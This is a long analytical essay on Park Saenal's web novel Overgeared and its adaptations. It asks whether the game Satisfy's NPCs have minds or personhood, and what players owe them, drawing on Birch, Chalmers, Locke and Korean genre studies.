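# Overgeared (Tembbal): game characters as minds and persons in Park Saenal's web novel

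## The novel, its author and the game Satisfy

*Overgeared* (Korean: 템빨, *Tembbal*) is a South Korean web novel by Park Saenal, who serialised it online from November 2014 to April 2024. Most of the story takes place inside Satisfy, a virtual-reality game with about two billion players. The hero, Shin Youngwoo, is a young man in debt who carries bricks on building sites and spends the rest of his time in the game, playing a mediocre warrior named Grid. On a quest he finds a rare book, uses it on himself instead of handing it over, and becomes Pagma's Successor, the heir of a legendary blacksmith. He grows rich from the items he forges and eventually rules a kingdom inside the game. Many of the people he deals with there are computer-controlled characters. They run smithies, lead churches, marry and plot revenge much as people do, which raises the question of whether they have minds and whether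 the players owe them anything.

TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, has the fullest summary of the opening. An earl in the game, Ashur, sends Grid to look for the book in a distant cave. Grid spends months searching and dies repeatedly, because the monsters on the way are around level 200 and he is in the seventies. When he gets the book, the earl becomes enraged and tries to kill him. Grid cannot win the fight, so he reads the book out of spite. It makes him the first player with a legendary class (a class is the trade or fighting style that determines what a character can learn), but it also wipes out his levels, and the earl kills him a moment later. After one more disaster, he comes back to life penniless in a village where the weakest monsters nearby are level 100. The only work he can manage is chopping logs for the blacksmith, and at the smithy he begins to see what his new class is good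 for.

TV Tropes is a better guide to the novel's events than to its numbers. Its page on the hero, *Grid (Greed) / Shin Youngwoo*, lists Youngwoo's debt as ten billion won in one entry and "at least 10 million" in another. The title includes both "Grid" and "Greed" because the Korean spelling can stand for either English word, and some translators choose "Greed".

The novel's title is an insult. *Tem* is short for the Korean loanword for "item", and *ppal* is slang for the boost that something gives. *New Novel Overgeared is Released! Chapters 1-10*, a note to readers by the official English translator, rainbowturtle, explains the word as gamers' slang for putting down players who owe their strength to items and not to skill. Since English has no equivalent, rainbowturtle made up "Overgeared" for the title and for names, and used "item effect" where the word appears in a sentence. Grid later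 gives the name to his own guild, a standing team of players. The insult is half fair to him, since much of his strength comes from his equipment, but he makes a good deal of that equipment himself.

### Publication and adaptations

Park published the novel on KakaoPage, a Korean platform that sells fiction by the chapter, and Maru Publishing brought it out in print. Wuxiaworld, which publishes the English translation, lists 2,059 chapters on its page for Park's *Overgeared*. The MangaUpdates database entry, *Overgeared (Novel)*, lists 2,060 chapters in 96 web volumes, as well as 57 printed volumes. The English translation began in October 2017, when the Korean text already had 678 chapters, and finished in June 2024.

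Sources disagree about who wrote *Overgeared*. TV Tropes credits Dong Wook Lee. Wuxiaworld credits Park Saenal (박새날), as does Yen Press, which publishes the comic in English. Its *Overgeared, Vol. 1*, by Team Argo, Monohumbug and Saenal, lists Saenal as the original author. This report accepts the publishers' credit because they had to license the work from its author.

That comic is a webtoon, a Korean comic formatted for reading on a phone. It began in April 2020, with Monohumbug of REDICE Studio adapting the text and Team Argo drawing it. An animated series followed, which *REDICE Studio's Overgeared Webtoon Gets Tempal TV Anime in October* (Pineda, 2026) describes as based on the webtoon, not directly on the novel. J.C.Staff animated the series, and it began airing in Japan on 2 October 2026, the date that Anitrendz's *Overgeared Gets New Trailer and Visual, October 2 Start Date* (2026)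 had announced in August. The series turns Youngwoo into a Japanese man, Takumi Nagamine, as MANTANWEB's *"Tempal ~The Power of Items~" to be adapted into a TV anime* confirms, and counts his family's debts in yen. The webtoon had already drawn complaints from readers of the novel over how much it changed. Anyone who cites a scene therefore has to say which version it comes from.

A real online game has also existed since 26 November 2026. Gray Games developed it, and Nexon, a large Korean game company, publishes it. In September, Inven Global's *Nexon Unveils Cinematic Teaser for 'TEMPPAL: OVERGEARED'* described a planned game for computers and phones in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, with large battles in which equipment matters most. Nexon had commercial reasons to want the title, since the series has more than 1.3 billion cumulative views in Korea, according to Inven Global's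 *Nexon Confirms Title for New MMORPG Based on Global Hit IP*.

### Where the novel comes from

In a November 2020 interview with Jo Hyun-na of the Korean film magazine Cine21, Park described loving books and video games as a child and wanting to write a book whose world worked like a game. The basic premise came from *Legendary Moonlight Sculptor*, Nam Hee-sung's earlier novel about a man who plays a virtual-reality game for money, and many of the details came from *Lineage*, a 1998 Korean online game. Park deliberately gave the hero no skill at the start so that readers could watch him grow, and expected them to feel for him more easily.

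Both debts place *Overgeared* in a genre that Korean critics call game fantasy. Popverse (2026) puts the series somewhere between isekai, in which a character crosses into another world, and LitRPG, in which the text displays game statistics to the reader. The Korean category fits it better. Moon Eun-hye (문은혜, 2024), in *게임판타지 웹소설의 장르관습 연구* ("A Study of the Genre Conventions of Game-Fantasy Web Novels"), uses the term only for stories with four elements: the status window, which shows a character's abilities as numbers; the quest; the level-up; and an overlap between the game world and the real one, so that events in either affect the other. Moon works from three very popular novels, *Legendary Moonlight Sculptor*, *Solo Leveling* and *Omniscient Reader's Viewpoint*. *Overgeared* is not one of them, but it meets the definition. Its characters read about their progress in message windows,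 and Grid makes his first big sale in the game, of swords worth 234,000 gold, just when his family needs real money for a debt of 800 million won.

Moon also traces the influence of *Lineage* to Koreans who were in their teens and twenties when it and *StarCraft* appeared in 1998. They absorbed the feel of such games over years of play, and some went on to write novels that reproduce it. Park closely fits this explanation, having described a childhood among games and written a plot with details from *Lineage*.

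Moon enters a dispute about work in the genre, whose heroes repeat dull tasks for hundreds of hours. Moon calls this *nogada*, also the everyday Korean word for manual labour on a building site. Earlier critics argued that these heroes willingly exploit themselves, and that their endless self-improvement makes capitalist habits look like fun. Moon thinks this leaves out too much. Following the game designer Jane McGonigal, Moon says that players also get work with a clear goal, the experience of success, ties to other people, and a part in something larger than themselves. Concern for the inhabitants of a game was part of the tradition before Park took it up. The hero of *Legendary Moonlight Sculptor*, for example, can bring his statues to life and treats them as companions rather than tools. For almost no pay, he also carves the likeness of a dead girl for her parents.

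*Overgeared* is an odd test of this argument because Youngwoo does *nogada* in both senses. He hauls bricks for wages, then logs in and chops wood. When the village blacksmith asks for 500 pieces of firewood, he cuts 1,000 because he has noticed that the work raises one of his statistics. In the early chapters he is motivated by money, which fits the critics' view, but later he has a guild, a family and subjects to look after, which is closer to Moon's.

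Park departs from the conventions in the hero's character. A web-novel episode in Korea runs to about 5,000 characters, and readers stop paying if the hero's frustrations last too long. According to Moon, this pressure produces what Koreans call a munchkin, a hero with overwhelming power, who must also be hard-working and decent if readers are to enjoy his victories. Grid gains the power and works hard, but he is not decent. An overview from a Korean site, which Wuxiaworld reproduces on its page for Park's novel, describes him as timid, selfish, greedy and quick to envy, and reports that many readers gave up on him early. The same overview calls him a mature adult by the later volumes and adds that people who stop before about chapter 90 find this hard to believe. Park seems to have lost a good part of the early audience by developing the character over such a long arc.

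### How Satisfy works

Satisfy is a massively multiplayer online role-playing game, in which all players share one lasting world and act in it through characters. A player enters it by lying in a capsule at home. In the story, the scientist Lim Cheolho developed the game with a team of researchers, and a company called S.A. Group runs it. Time in the game allegedly passes three times as fast as outside. Television channels in the novel nevertheless broadcast events from the game live, a difficulty that TV Tropes points out and Park leaves unexplained.

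Players grow stronger by gaining levels. Each level gives Grid ten points to distribute among statistics such as strength, stamina and intelligence, which limit what he can do. One of the sword techniques he inherits from Pagma uses 1,200 mana, the fuel for special abilities, at a time when he has about 500. In a remedy typical of the book, he chooses as his reward for a large battle a cloak that adds 200 to his intelligence and so raises his mana. Item ratings run from normal through rare, epic, unique and legendary to mythical. An ordinary blacksmith has to work up slowly to the better ones, but Grid's class starts him at the highest grade of the craft, when the best ordinary blacksmith among the players has only just reached the intermediate grade. His class also lets him use any weapon or armour whatever its requirements, though the item loses some of its power if he falls short of them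 or does not fully understand how it works.

Hidden classes of this kind are another convention that Moon describes. Only one player on the server can have each class, which conflicts with the fairness that an online game is supposed to offer, and Moon compares such classes to a bug.

A quest is a task with a reward for success and often a penalty for failure. Quests have grades, from E for the firewood quest to S for the hardest, and players do not always choose them. Shortly after his class change, Grid finds followers of Yatan, an evil god, preparing to sacrifice a young woman. A knight asks Grid for help. Grid is about to refuse when he trips and sends a boulder down on one of the cultists, which commits him to an S-grade quest to rescue her.

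Death in Satisfy carries heavy penalties, which can be worked out from what happens to Grid. While searching for the book, he falls from level 79 to level 73 through repeated deaths, which would fit a loss of one level per death, and he also loses equipment. The earl then kills him at level 1, and he drops to −1. TV Tropes attributes the loss of these two levels to the failed quest. It seems that an ordinary death takes no levels from a character who is already at the bottom, whereas a quest penalty applies at any level. When he dies in the rescue and fails that quest too, he loses two more levels and falls to −3. Beginners do not normally receive quests with such penalties, so nobody was supposed to discover that negative levels exist. Grid eventually benefits from them, because he gains ten points for each of the four extra levels he has to climb and returns to level 1 with 40 more points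 than any other newcomer.

Grid also loses time when the earl kills him. He cannot log in again for 12 hours, which would be a day and a half in Satisfy if the threefold rate holds. Youngwoo himself is unharmed. He sleeps, does a day's labour, and logs back in.

### Players, NPCs and persons

The blacksmith with the firewood is an NPC, or non-player character, which means the computer controls him. Players are human beings who enter Satisfy from the real world through a capsule. In chapter 17 of Wuxiaworld's *Overgeared*, the blacksmith, whom Park simply names Smith, teaches Grid to smelt iron. He lectures first, then asks whether words alone are too difficult and offers to demonstrate. He measures out iron, coke and limestone, and sweat soaks his face as he works the furnace.

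A reader can ask whether Smith is sentient and whether he is a person. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain or joy, so the first question includes whether the heat feels like anything to him. A description of sweat does not answer it, because a program could draw sweat on a figure that feels nothing. Personhood is the standing of a being whose interests and choices others must respect for its own sake. A player who cheats Smith wrongs him if he is a person, but otherwise has at worst spoiled a useful source of quests. At least in principle, a being could have one property without the other. Most people accept that a mouse feels pain, for example, but few think that they have to respect its choices.

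Five other NPCs matter more to the story than Smith does. Khan, whose name some translators spell Kahn, owns a smithy in Winston and becomes Grid's teacher. Irene, the young woman from the temple of Yatan, is an earl's daughter whom Grid later marries. Lord is their son. Piaro wants revenge. Grid meets him in a canyon and, in the anime, at first refuses to help him. Braham is a soul without a body. Pagma was to make him a vessel but died before doing so, and Braham wants Grid to finish it.

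## Who controls the NPCs: the company, the game AI and the rules

A designer at S.A. Group may have written Smith's demand for 500 pieces of firewood into the game years before Grid arrived. The game AI, which runs Satisfy, may have invented it that morning to suit a penniless newcomer. Or Smith himself may have wanted the firewood. Grid cannot tell, because he sees only the blacksmith's request and the quest window that comes with it.

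Readers who call the NPCs independent can therefore mean that S.A. Group no longer steers the game AI, that an NPC can do things nobody scripted, or that an NPC makes its own decisions rather than being the game AI's puppet. An unscripted NPC could still be a puppet. In a tabletop role-playing game, for example, the game master makes up an innkeeper's lines on the spot, so the innkeeper has no script, but the game master makes every choice the innkeeper seems to make.

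### S.A. Group and its software

S.A. Group, which is based in Korea, can shut a whole country out of Satisfy. According to the TV Tropes page on Park's novel, China sends combat jets into South Korean airspace in chapter 1100, after Grid foils another of its attempts to dominate the game. The company then closes its Chinese branches and servers and blocks every Chinese player, and the Chinese government apologises publicly.

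The company also restricts sex in the game to keep it family-friendly. Players can have sex only with a spouse of the opposite sex, and only once per month of game time. The rule also limits the marriage of Grid's wife Irene, an NPC, regardless of what she might want.

These are powers to shut people out and forbid things, which is different from making a particular NPC do a particular thing. The staff mostly appear as spectators. In the anime's first episode, the game's creators are already watching Grid closely, and in the fifth they pity him for selling a legendary sword that could soon have earned him far more.

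TV Tropes reports that Lim Cheolho, the scientist behind the game (the wiki has the surname as Lee), and an assistant, Nahee, can explain how Grid got his class only as a coincidence. Earl Ashur's quest for the book had requirements that a player could meet only in the city of Patrian. Grid had spent a year building up a reputation there and met them all without intending to. He still would have missed the class if he hadn't been stubborn enough to continue a search that a sensible player would have given up, and greedy and dishonest enough to keep the book.

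Nobody at S.A. Group seems to have picked Grid, but that does not mean the game AI did. Programmers often write rules with consequences they didn't expect, and Grid's negative levels are an example.

Lim cannot see another cause, which is that Park needed a bad player to become a great blacksmith. Seo Jae-in (서재인, 2025), in *한국 웹소설에 나타난 시스템 모티프 분석* ("An Analysis of the System Motif in Korean Web Novels"), examines the windows and quests through which heroes deal with their worlds. Seo does not discuss *Overgeared*, but one of the examples is similar. The head of an acting agency gets one chance to choose an actor from a list of riddling descriptions, chooses while drunk, and happens to pick the future's leading male star. Seo compares the system in such a plot to a deus ex machina, since it confirms a lucky guess as the right decision and the hero cannot really lose. Grid's theft of the book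 works in much the same way, except that he immediately loses 72 levels when he gains the legendary class. Park at least admits the contrivance by having Lim call it a coincidence.

Another detail hints that the game AI has some discretion. Whenever a player unlocks one of the higher hidden classes, the method of unlocking it changes to keep these classes hidden. If the game AI thinks up the new method, it is designing part of the game by itself, but the change could also be maintenance by S.A. Group's staff. TV Tropes does not identify who is responsible.

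The other detail concerns Huroi, a player imprisoned in the dungeon of Winston Castle by the Mero Company, the villains of the Winston chapters. An NPC with the title "Apostle of Justice" was supposed to rescue him. But Huroi had given Grid crucial information about the company, so, according to TV Tropes, "the game decided to substitute in Grid". The change fits the circumstances so well that it looks like judgement, but a rule about who qualifies as a rescuer could also produce it.

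S.A. Group does not reverse any of the game AI's decisions in these episodes. There was no way to check whether the company could, or exactly which decisions the game AI may make alone.

### Grid's complaint about his luck

Satisfy has run for more than two years, and nobody has proved that it has a bug. The closest thing to a complaint is Grid's accusation that the developers are manipulating the game's random numbers against him. They have to admit that his results would look suspicious to an impartial observer.

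His work at the forge gives some idea of what he means. For an order from Winston's administrator he makes seven swords, of which three are normal, one rare, two epic and one legendary. A set of leather clothing for the cold north comes out as three normal pieces, one rare and one epic. Half of these twelve items have the lowest rating, though he began at the highest grade of the craft. But one legendary item hardly suggests bad luck, and quality also depends on the materials and on how much work he puts in. Without the odds for a smith of his rank, these results can't show whether he is right.

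Low ratings also helped him somewhat. Each item he made could raise his statistics, and because so many turned out poorly, he kept getting these small gains for longer than the game's designers expected. This makes it less likely that anyone rigged the ratings to hold him back.

Seo describes systems of this kind as black boxes. Their users cannot read the code, so they have to guess the rules from patterns in the results. Grid is in this position, and so is everyone who takes the clean record as proof that Satisfy works perfectly. To show that something is a bug, a player would have to know what the game was supposed to do. Likewise, if an NPC behaves oddly, a player cannot tell whether the software failed, a designer planned the behavior, or the NPC thought of it.

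### How affinity works

Much of what NPCs do depends on affinity, the game's numerical measure of how much an NPC or a group of NPCs likes a player. The simplest way to earn it is through deeds. When Grid gets Huroi out of the dungeon, he completes a quest that raises his affinity with the residents of Winston to the maximum. They offer him their best hospitality and share their belongings with him. After he helps to destroy the Mero Company, the town names him a hero and the residents treat him better still, even though his affinity with them was already at the maximum.

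When Grid keeps the book in Patrian, he loses all affinity with Earl Ashur and, at the same moment, with the people of the city. The guards have orders to kill him on sight, and the game makes him choose another place to come back to life. An earl can give his guards that order, but he can't make a whole city dislike someone. Because everyone's attitude changes at once, it looks more like a single number dropping to zero than thousands of people each forming an opinion.

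Grid also receives affinity that he has done nothing to earn. All intermediate blacksmith NPCs are friendly to him because his blacksmithing skill is at master level, and advanced ones recognise and worship him because he is Pagma's Successor. These hidden effects apply even to smiths he has never met. A title that came with his class, "One who Became a Legend", also makes NPCs in general more favourable to him.

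Numbers like these change how characters deal with each other, which is the part of Seo's study most relevant to *Overgeared*. Seo argues that once a window displays a relationship as data, the relationship becomes a kind of object that the hero can inspect and work on. In one novel, a reporter reborn as a would-be actor has a map of everyone he knows. When he selects a name, he sees a short history and that person's present feelings towards him. The lines between people darken as they grow closer. After one quest, the map expands to five degrees of separation, and he can reach strangers in the film business through friends of friends. He sorts people into those he needs and those he does not, and plans how to make the useful ones like him.

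The early Grid, who avoids people unless he can exploit them, would have found such a map useful. But the actor's map records feelings that people already have, while Grid's class produces them. The class first gives Grid a high score with an advanced blacksmith, and the blacksmith's admiration follows. Satisfy therefore goes further than Seo's examples, because its rules shape the NPCs' attitudes as well as report them.

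They do not settle everything. Grid already has his favourable title when he wakes up penniless in Bairan, yet the NPCs there show him no sympathy. The carriage to Winston costs 10 gold, and he can haggle the price down only to 8 gold and 90 silver, although he has just 3 gold and 11 silver. Smith makes him chop wood before taking him seriously. Khan lends him a valuable greatsword only after Grid proves that he is Pagma's Successor by showing him one of Pagma's sword techniques. The hidden effect should have made this proof unnecessary if Khan is an advanced-grade blacksmith, but TV Tropes does not give his grade.

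So affinity seems to influence an NPC's behaviour without determining it. That still falls far short of independence, since a designer can script a minimum price or a test of worth as easily as a greeting.

### Persuading an NPC

Huroi, a player from Mongolia, is a better test. His class, Orator, lets him change quests by talking to NPCs. In the anime's third episode, he is arranging to work for the Mero Company when he changes his mind and sides with the villagers, going to speak to their lord, Earl Steim. He tells Grid that getting involved in the NPCs' own stories opens secret quests. After the company captures him, his quest changes again. He will earn a second class if he stays logged in for 50 hours of real time, which would be about six days in a cell at the threefold rate.

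Grid's class makes blacksmiths like him before he speaks, while Huroi, an Orator, has to say something to win NPCs over. If any speech would work, his class is just another modifier, and the NPCs he wins over are no freer than the blacksmiths. If a good argument succeeds where a bad one fails, then something on the NPCs' side is following the argument, and no designer could have scripted a reply to everything Huroi might say.

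It helps Huroi that the quests come from NPCs. Seo compares a quest from *Final Fantasy XIV*, a real online game, with one from the novel about the actor. The first comes from an NPC named in the quest text, while the second has no giver. In most web novels of this type, the system itself hands out the tasks. In *Overgeared*, quests often come from NPCs, as they do in the real games. Ashur wants a book and Khan wants proof, or at least they behave as if they do, so a player can negotiate with them.

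NPCs also cheat. The Mero Company has Grid and another player, Euphemina, compete to forge the better dagger. When Grid is about to win, Valmont and Rabbit, who are behind the contest, have him arrested before anyone can judge his work. Rabbit then gives Euphemina a quest to help Grid escape. Such treachery is common in scripted games, so it proves little by itself.

The corrupt popes of the Church of Rebecca, which worships a goddess of light, are harder to explain. They use the church for their own ends but, according to TV Tropes, delude themselves that they are carrying out the goddess's will, which saves them from penalties in the game. If that is right, the rules bind NPCs as well as players, and the penalty depends on what the offender believes. A villain who only followed a script would not need to deceive himself. This is probably the best evidence that some NPCs do more than follow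 a script, although it rests on a fan's one-sentence summary of two long storylines.

New behaviour alone would not be enough. Satisfy has a group of twelve golems, and whenever one falls, the others strengthen themselves against whatever killed it. Grid's guild tries to destroy the last six together, but two members quarrel over who gets to finish theirs, and that golem survives with defences against almost everything the guild has used. Nobody planned that particular golem. A single rule produced it, and nothing in the story requires it to have wanted anything. An anonymous reader on the site c4ss1usgarden remarks that players who support or oppress NPCs can lead them to develop new skills, and mentions Piaro and the old blacksmith. The same caution applies here, because although their abilities may well depend on how people treat them, the golem's do too.

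### One mind or many

Even if Huroi's arguments matter and the popes really deceive themselves, the game AI could still be playing all the NPCs, as a game master plays an innkeeper. Quarrels between NPCs would not rule this out, because one chess program can play both sides of a game.

A follower of Yatan possesses Winston's administrator and steals a shield that Grid has forged. The story treats what the administrator does while possessed as someone else's doing, which implies that he normally acts for himself. This distinguishes the two characters, but it doesn't rule out a single author behind both, since Park writes both of them.

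The game AI steers NPCs with roles and rewards, but this does not make them puppets, because it steers human players in the same way. The recasting of Huroi's rescuer is an example. The part of the Apostle of Justice existed before anyone in particular filled it, which suggests that the game AI treats its NPCs as parts to fill. Yet Grid, a human player, took the part and kept his own will. Satisfy also repeatedly pushes him into heroic quests, and nobody concludes from this that he has no will.

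What the NPCs know would be better evidence. They would look like separate minds if each knew only what he or she had seen or heard, and like a single mind if a secret told to one regularly affected the behaviour of another who could not have learned it. Patrian's sudden hostility slightly favours a single mind, but a shared score could also explain it, as could news of the quarrel with the earl spreading quickly.

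The makers of Satisfy presumably know the answer, and the late chapters may give it. The TV Tropes page on the novel dates from when the story was approaching its 2,000th chapter, and Wuxiaworld's overview is older, from shortly after the webtoon began. Neither covers the ending, and there was no way to check what it reveals about the game AI's aims or about why Lim and the other scientists built the game.

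## Whether the NPCs have minds, and what players owe them

Most players in Satisfy treat NPCs as props. Grid and his guild come to see them as sentient and self-aware, and TV Tropes takes the guild's side, calling this "what they really are". The wiki gives no argument for it. Park's case has to be pieced together from what the characters do, and it seems to run like this:

1. NPCs remember, plan, love and grieve in ways that no quest requires.
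2. The best explanation is that they have minds.
3. It is wrong to use a being with a mind as a prop.

The NPCs' minds would have to include sentience for players to owe them anything, since a chess program also plans, in a sense, and nobody owes it anything. Sentience alone would only give the NPCs a claim against being hurt for fun. For players to owe respect to an NPC's choices, the NPC would have to be a person.

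Grid does not apply the argument consistently. In the anime he needs a rare material for a cloak, and frost orcs drop it less than 1% of the time, so he sets out to kill many of them. Moe Sucks' *Generic (Power) Fantasy* (2026), a blogger's weekly anime review, reports that the orcs are making small talk before he arrives. No quest requires small talk, so the orcs seem to qualify for the same protection as the blacksmiths. The game does not discourage killing human NPCs either. When Grid kills Leo, a knight of Winston, he gets the title "Knight Slayer" and a permanent bonus to his strength and stamina.

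### Khan, his son and his death

Grid meets Khan when five thugs are trying to force the old man to give up his smithy to the Mero Company. TV Tropes describes the rescue as the start of Grid's first genuine friendship and says he did not expect a reward. But the same wiki's page on Grid says he protects the smithy for a quest, and he receives a combat skill just for accepting it. His speech to the thugs also suggests mixed motives. He tells them that he cannot forgive people who fail to look after the elderly, and that they remind him of the company he owes money to.

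He then kills all five, the first with an arrow held like a dagger. If Khan is a person, the thugs presumably are too. Defending Khan may well justify killing them, but unlike breaking a prop, killing them needs a justification.

Khan goes on to teach Grid. He advises Grid to auction his best pieces and notices that Grid's hammer is not good enough for his class. Both a fond teacher and a well-designed tutorial would do this.

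His grief looks like better evidence. In the anime's sixth episode he asks Grid to visit the grave of his son, Oliver, and Grid is surprised that even NPCs care about their families. Moe Sucks asks whether they really care or are only obeying their programming, and whether Oliver was ever alive. Oliver may have been an NPC who lived and died in Satisfy, or the game may have started with his grave and a sad story already in place.

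If Khan can feel anything, his grief for his son Oliver can be real even if Oliver never lived. Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1921 that the world could have begun five minutes ago, full of people who remember a past that never happened. Some of them would be mourning people who never existed, and it would hurt just as much. If Khan's grief is real, whoever wrote the story made an old man mourn a son for the sake of a plot.

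The grave is weak evidence that Khan has a mind, because it leads to a quest. When Grid's bond with Khan reaches its maximum, the ghosts of Khan's family appear and Grid gets the first quest of his new class. A designer could have written Khan as a grieving father to lead players to that quest. It would be stronger evidence if Khan mourned when no player was there to see it.

Grid's reactions are also a poor guide to whether the NPCs have minds. The ghosts frighten him so badly that he wets himself, although he knows he is in a game. He could likewise love a blacksmith in the game without having decided whether the blacksmith is conscious.

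Grid's response to Khan's death is harder to explain away. His guildmate Lauel expects him to go berserk and send the army after the player guild Immortal. Instead, according to TV Tropes, Grid holds a press conference and asks the game's other two billion players to kill Immortal's members over and over. He offers one of his own items for every kill, regardless of the expense. Khan can no longer give him affinity or quests, so profit does not explain this well. He might be trying to deter attacks on his other people, but a far smaller bounty would do that.

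The revenge also depends on a difference between players and NPCs. Immortal's members come back after each death, losing some levels and equipment, so Grid has to have them killed repeatedly for the punishment to matter much. If Khan came back the same way, there would be little to avenge. This suggests that ordinary NPCs stay dead, although there may be exceptions, since the world has ghosts. TV Tropes mentions Khan's death only to explain the revenge and doesn't say whether he ever returns.

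If NPC deaths are permanent, players cannot carry over the habits they learned fighting each other. Grid once sacrifices Huroi to a powerful vampire to save the rest of the party, but Huroi is a player who volunteered and comes back afterwards. The NPCs Grid meets in the Church of Rebecca cannot come back. When he fights the church's corrupt elders, he first shelters the prostitutes there, but the elders then use the women as shields. If even one elder escapes to the Sahara Empire, a war could engulf millions. Grid weighs those lives against the women's and stabs through the women.

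Grid would not have needed to weigh anything if he thought the NPCs were props. He may still not respect them as persons, since many people believe that killing an innocent person is wrong even to prevent a war. But that dispute is about how to treat people, and Grid now faces it with NPCs.

### Irene, Lord and Braham

Irene's marriage to Grid raises the question of consent. In the anime's eleventh episode, her father, Earl Steim, suspects that Grid is a con artist trying to seduce her, but allows the marriage after Grid defeats one of his best knights. TV Tropes calls the marriage happy and says the couple dote on each other. That is reassuring, but neither it nor her father's permission shows that she was free to refuse Grid. The title that makes NPCs favour Grid was also influencing her before he spoke.

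Irene would also need to know what she was agreeing to. Her husband has another body, another family and a life in a world she cannot enter. If she believes he is an ordinary man of her own world, he has kept from her something most wives would want to know.

Grid's reasons for trusting Irene are also a little uncomfortable. After a girl he had loved for years toys with his feelings, he spends months trusting no women except NPCs such as Irene. This could be a compliment to her, but if he trusts her because he thinks an NPC cannot betray him, he is counting on her not having a will of her own.

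Grid and Irene's son, Lord, is a different case because Grid helped create him. Grid spoils the boy, disciplines him, and would spend all day with him if he could. Grid's duties as a ruler often leave Lord with Irene, tutors, and a group of young girls whom the church had meant to brainwash and train as weapons. Because game time runs three times as fast as real time, Lord also goes a full day and night without his father whenever Youngwoo sleeps for eight hours.

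A player who tires of a game can normally stop playing. If Lord has a mind, Grid can't do that without abandoning his child. Like many parents, he would have a duty to stay even if he never meant to take on anything so serious.

Braham, a soul without a body, raises the question of whether identity depends on having one. In the anime, the vessel that Pagma never made for him was to be made of Pavranium, a living metal. In a computer game, Braham differs little from a character with a body, such as Khan, because Khan's body is itself something the software displays. Braham's soul could be the memories and character traits that the game stores for him, and the vessel could be a new body to attach them to.

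John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that someone remains the same person over time because they are conscious of their past, not because they have the same body. On this view Braham would survive the move as long as he remembered his earlier life. The standard objection is that memories can be duplicated. If the game AI put the same memories into two vessels, each would wake up believing he was Braham, and they could not both be right. Players avoid this problem because the human being in the capsule shows who has come back, but Braham has no human being outside the game to settle the question.

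Braham would also depend on whoever made his body. Grid once cleverly stops the rival Giant Guild from being an enemy by forging its leader, Chris, a greatsword that only Grid can repair. A vessel that only Grid could repair would give him power over Braham for as long as Braham lived in it, so a decent smith who thought Braham was a person would not build one.

### Whether affection set by a number is sincere

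Affinity is the obvious objection to this. In chapter 17, before Grid has smelted anything, the game offers him 30 points of affinity with the blacksmith Smith if he succeeds. The next quest offers the maximum, and the penalty for failing it is "Smith's disappointment", after which Smith would give him no work for a while. The game lists Smith's feelings as rewards and penalties before he has had any reason to feel them. When Smith lets Grid use as much iron ore as he likes, the narrator attributes this to high affinity.

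The usual reply is that human affection has causes too. In the chapter, for example, Smith gives Grid some jaffa, a metal worth one gold per 300 grams, and Grid comes to like the blacksmith more and more. This change is not much nobler than the one in Smith, though no window appears to announce it.

A feeling can have a cause and still be sincere. It seems to matter more whether the cause is also a reason for the feeling. Smith has watched Grid, a beginner, heat the furnace in five minutes. Smith himself barely managed it in ten, so he has a good reason to admire Grid. But Grid is following translucent arrows that show him where to put his foot and how fast to pump, so Smith is partly mistaken about what he is admiring, as people often are.

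Smith may even give more than the quest requires. The quest window lists a reward of 300 grams of jaffa, but Smith hands over three pieces as a memento of Grid's first smelting, and the narrator says each piece weighs 700 grams to a kilogram. That is seven to ten times the listed reward. Park could easily have made an arithmetic mistake, but if not, this is a small example of an NPC being kind when no quest required it.

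The reply works less well for the advanced blacksmiths who worship Grid as Pagma's Successor without having seen him do anything. They might have some reason to, since people revere the heirs of great men, but a human admirer who met the heir and found him greedy and rude could reconsider. If the class effect prevents the blacksmiths from reconsidering, it looks uncomfortably like the brainwashing planned for the girls who now look after Lord.

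Imposed reverence doesn't show that the blacksmiths have no minds. People who are drugged or indoctrinated into devotion still have feelings, and we conclude that someone has wronged them. The imposed reverence is a reason to doubt the worth of an NPC's praise and, if the NPC is also sentient, to object to the class.

A similar doubt applies to the players' kindness, since players usually gain from treating NPCs well. Grid is a fair king who cares about his subjects' happiness, but TV Tropes says he is mostly motivated by the money a prosperous territory brings in. When an envoy from the Sahara Empire demands that he kneel and hand over 72% of his kingdom's GDP, he complies for the sake of his people, though the empire would also have crushed him if he had refused. A ruler who saw his subjects purely as assets might do the same. Grid's revenge for Khan is much better evidence of what he believes,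 because he sacrifices so much for so little gain.

### Whether behaviour can show experience

Grid could be sincere and still be wrong. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of animal and machine sentience, discusses this problem in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025). An animal's cry is some evidence of pain because the animal did not learn to cry from descriptions of pain. An AI trained on human writing has learned how people in pain talk, so it can produce the same words whether or not it feels anything. Birch expects many users to mistake such role-play for a human-like companion.

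The point applies even if Satisfy's AI did not learn from human writing. A game's makers want its characters to seem alive, so Smith's pale face and trembling voice are no better evidence of a mind than his sweat at the furnace.

One possibility Birch leaves open is that a conscious subject lies behind all the characters an AI system plays and is quite unlike any of them. In Satisfy, this would mean that the game AI had experiences while Khan himself had none. Players would then have duties to the game AI, but comforting Khan might do nothing to fulfil them.

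David Chalmers makes the more hopeful case in *Reality+* (2022). He argues that virtual worlds are real, so "it's only a game" is no reason to dismiss what happens in one. He also imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. It would be odd for consciousness to vanish at one particular replacement, and almost as odd for it to fade while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers concludes that a good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious.

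This would mean that Khan could be conscious, but not that he is, because a program can imitate what a blacksmith does without reproducing anything like a blacksmith's brain. The answer depends on how the NPCs work internally, which players have no way to examine.

Moe Sucks raises a different objection. If the NPCs really had thoughts and feelings, Satisfy would contain actual AI and "not just a bunch of if/then statements", and this ought to be the biggest story in the world. The contrast is a bit too quick, since a computer simulating a whole brain would also be following simple rules. But the point about the news is a good one, because two billion people visit these characters and most treat them as objects. The players may all have missed something enormous, but it's at least as likely that Park cared more about Grid's friendships than about how the outside world would react to the NPCs.

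### What the narrator and the NPCs know

Readers have a kind of evidence that players lack, because a narrator can report what a character feels, and such reports are normally true within the story. In chapter 17, Park's narrator says that Smith is concerned about how Grid is getting on, and later that he "felt admiration". Smith also cannot understand why Grid hands back 100 ready-made arrow shafts.

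However, according to the translator's note under the chapter, this version is a re-edit that changed the narration from first person to third. The editors missed one pronoun, so Smith still asks "me" a question in a trembling voice. Grid narrated the earlier version, so Smith's concern was Grid's reading of the old man's face, but in the third person it looks like a fact.

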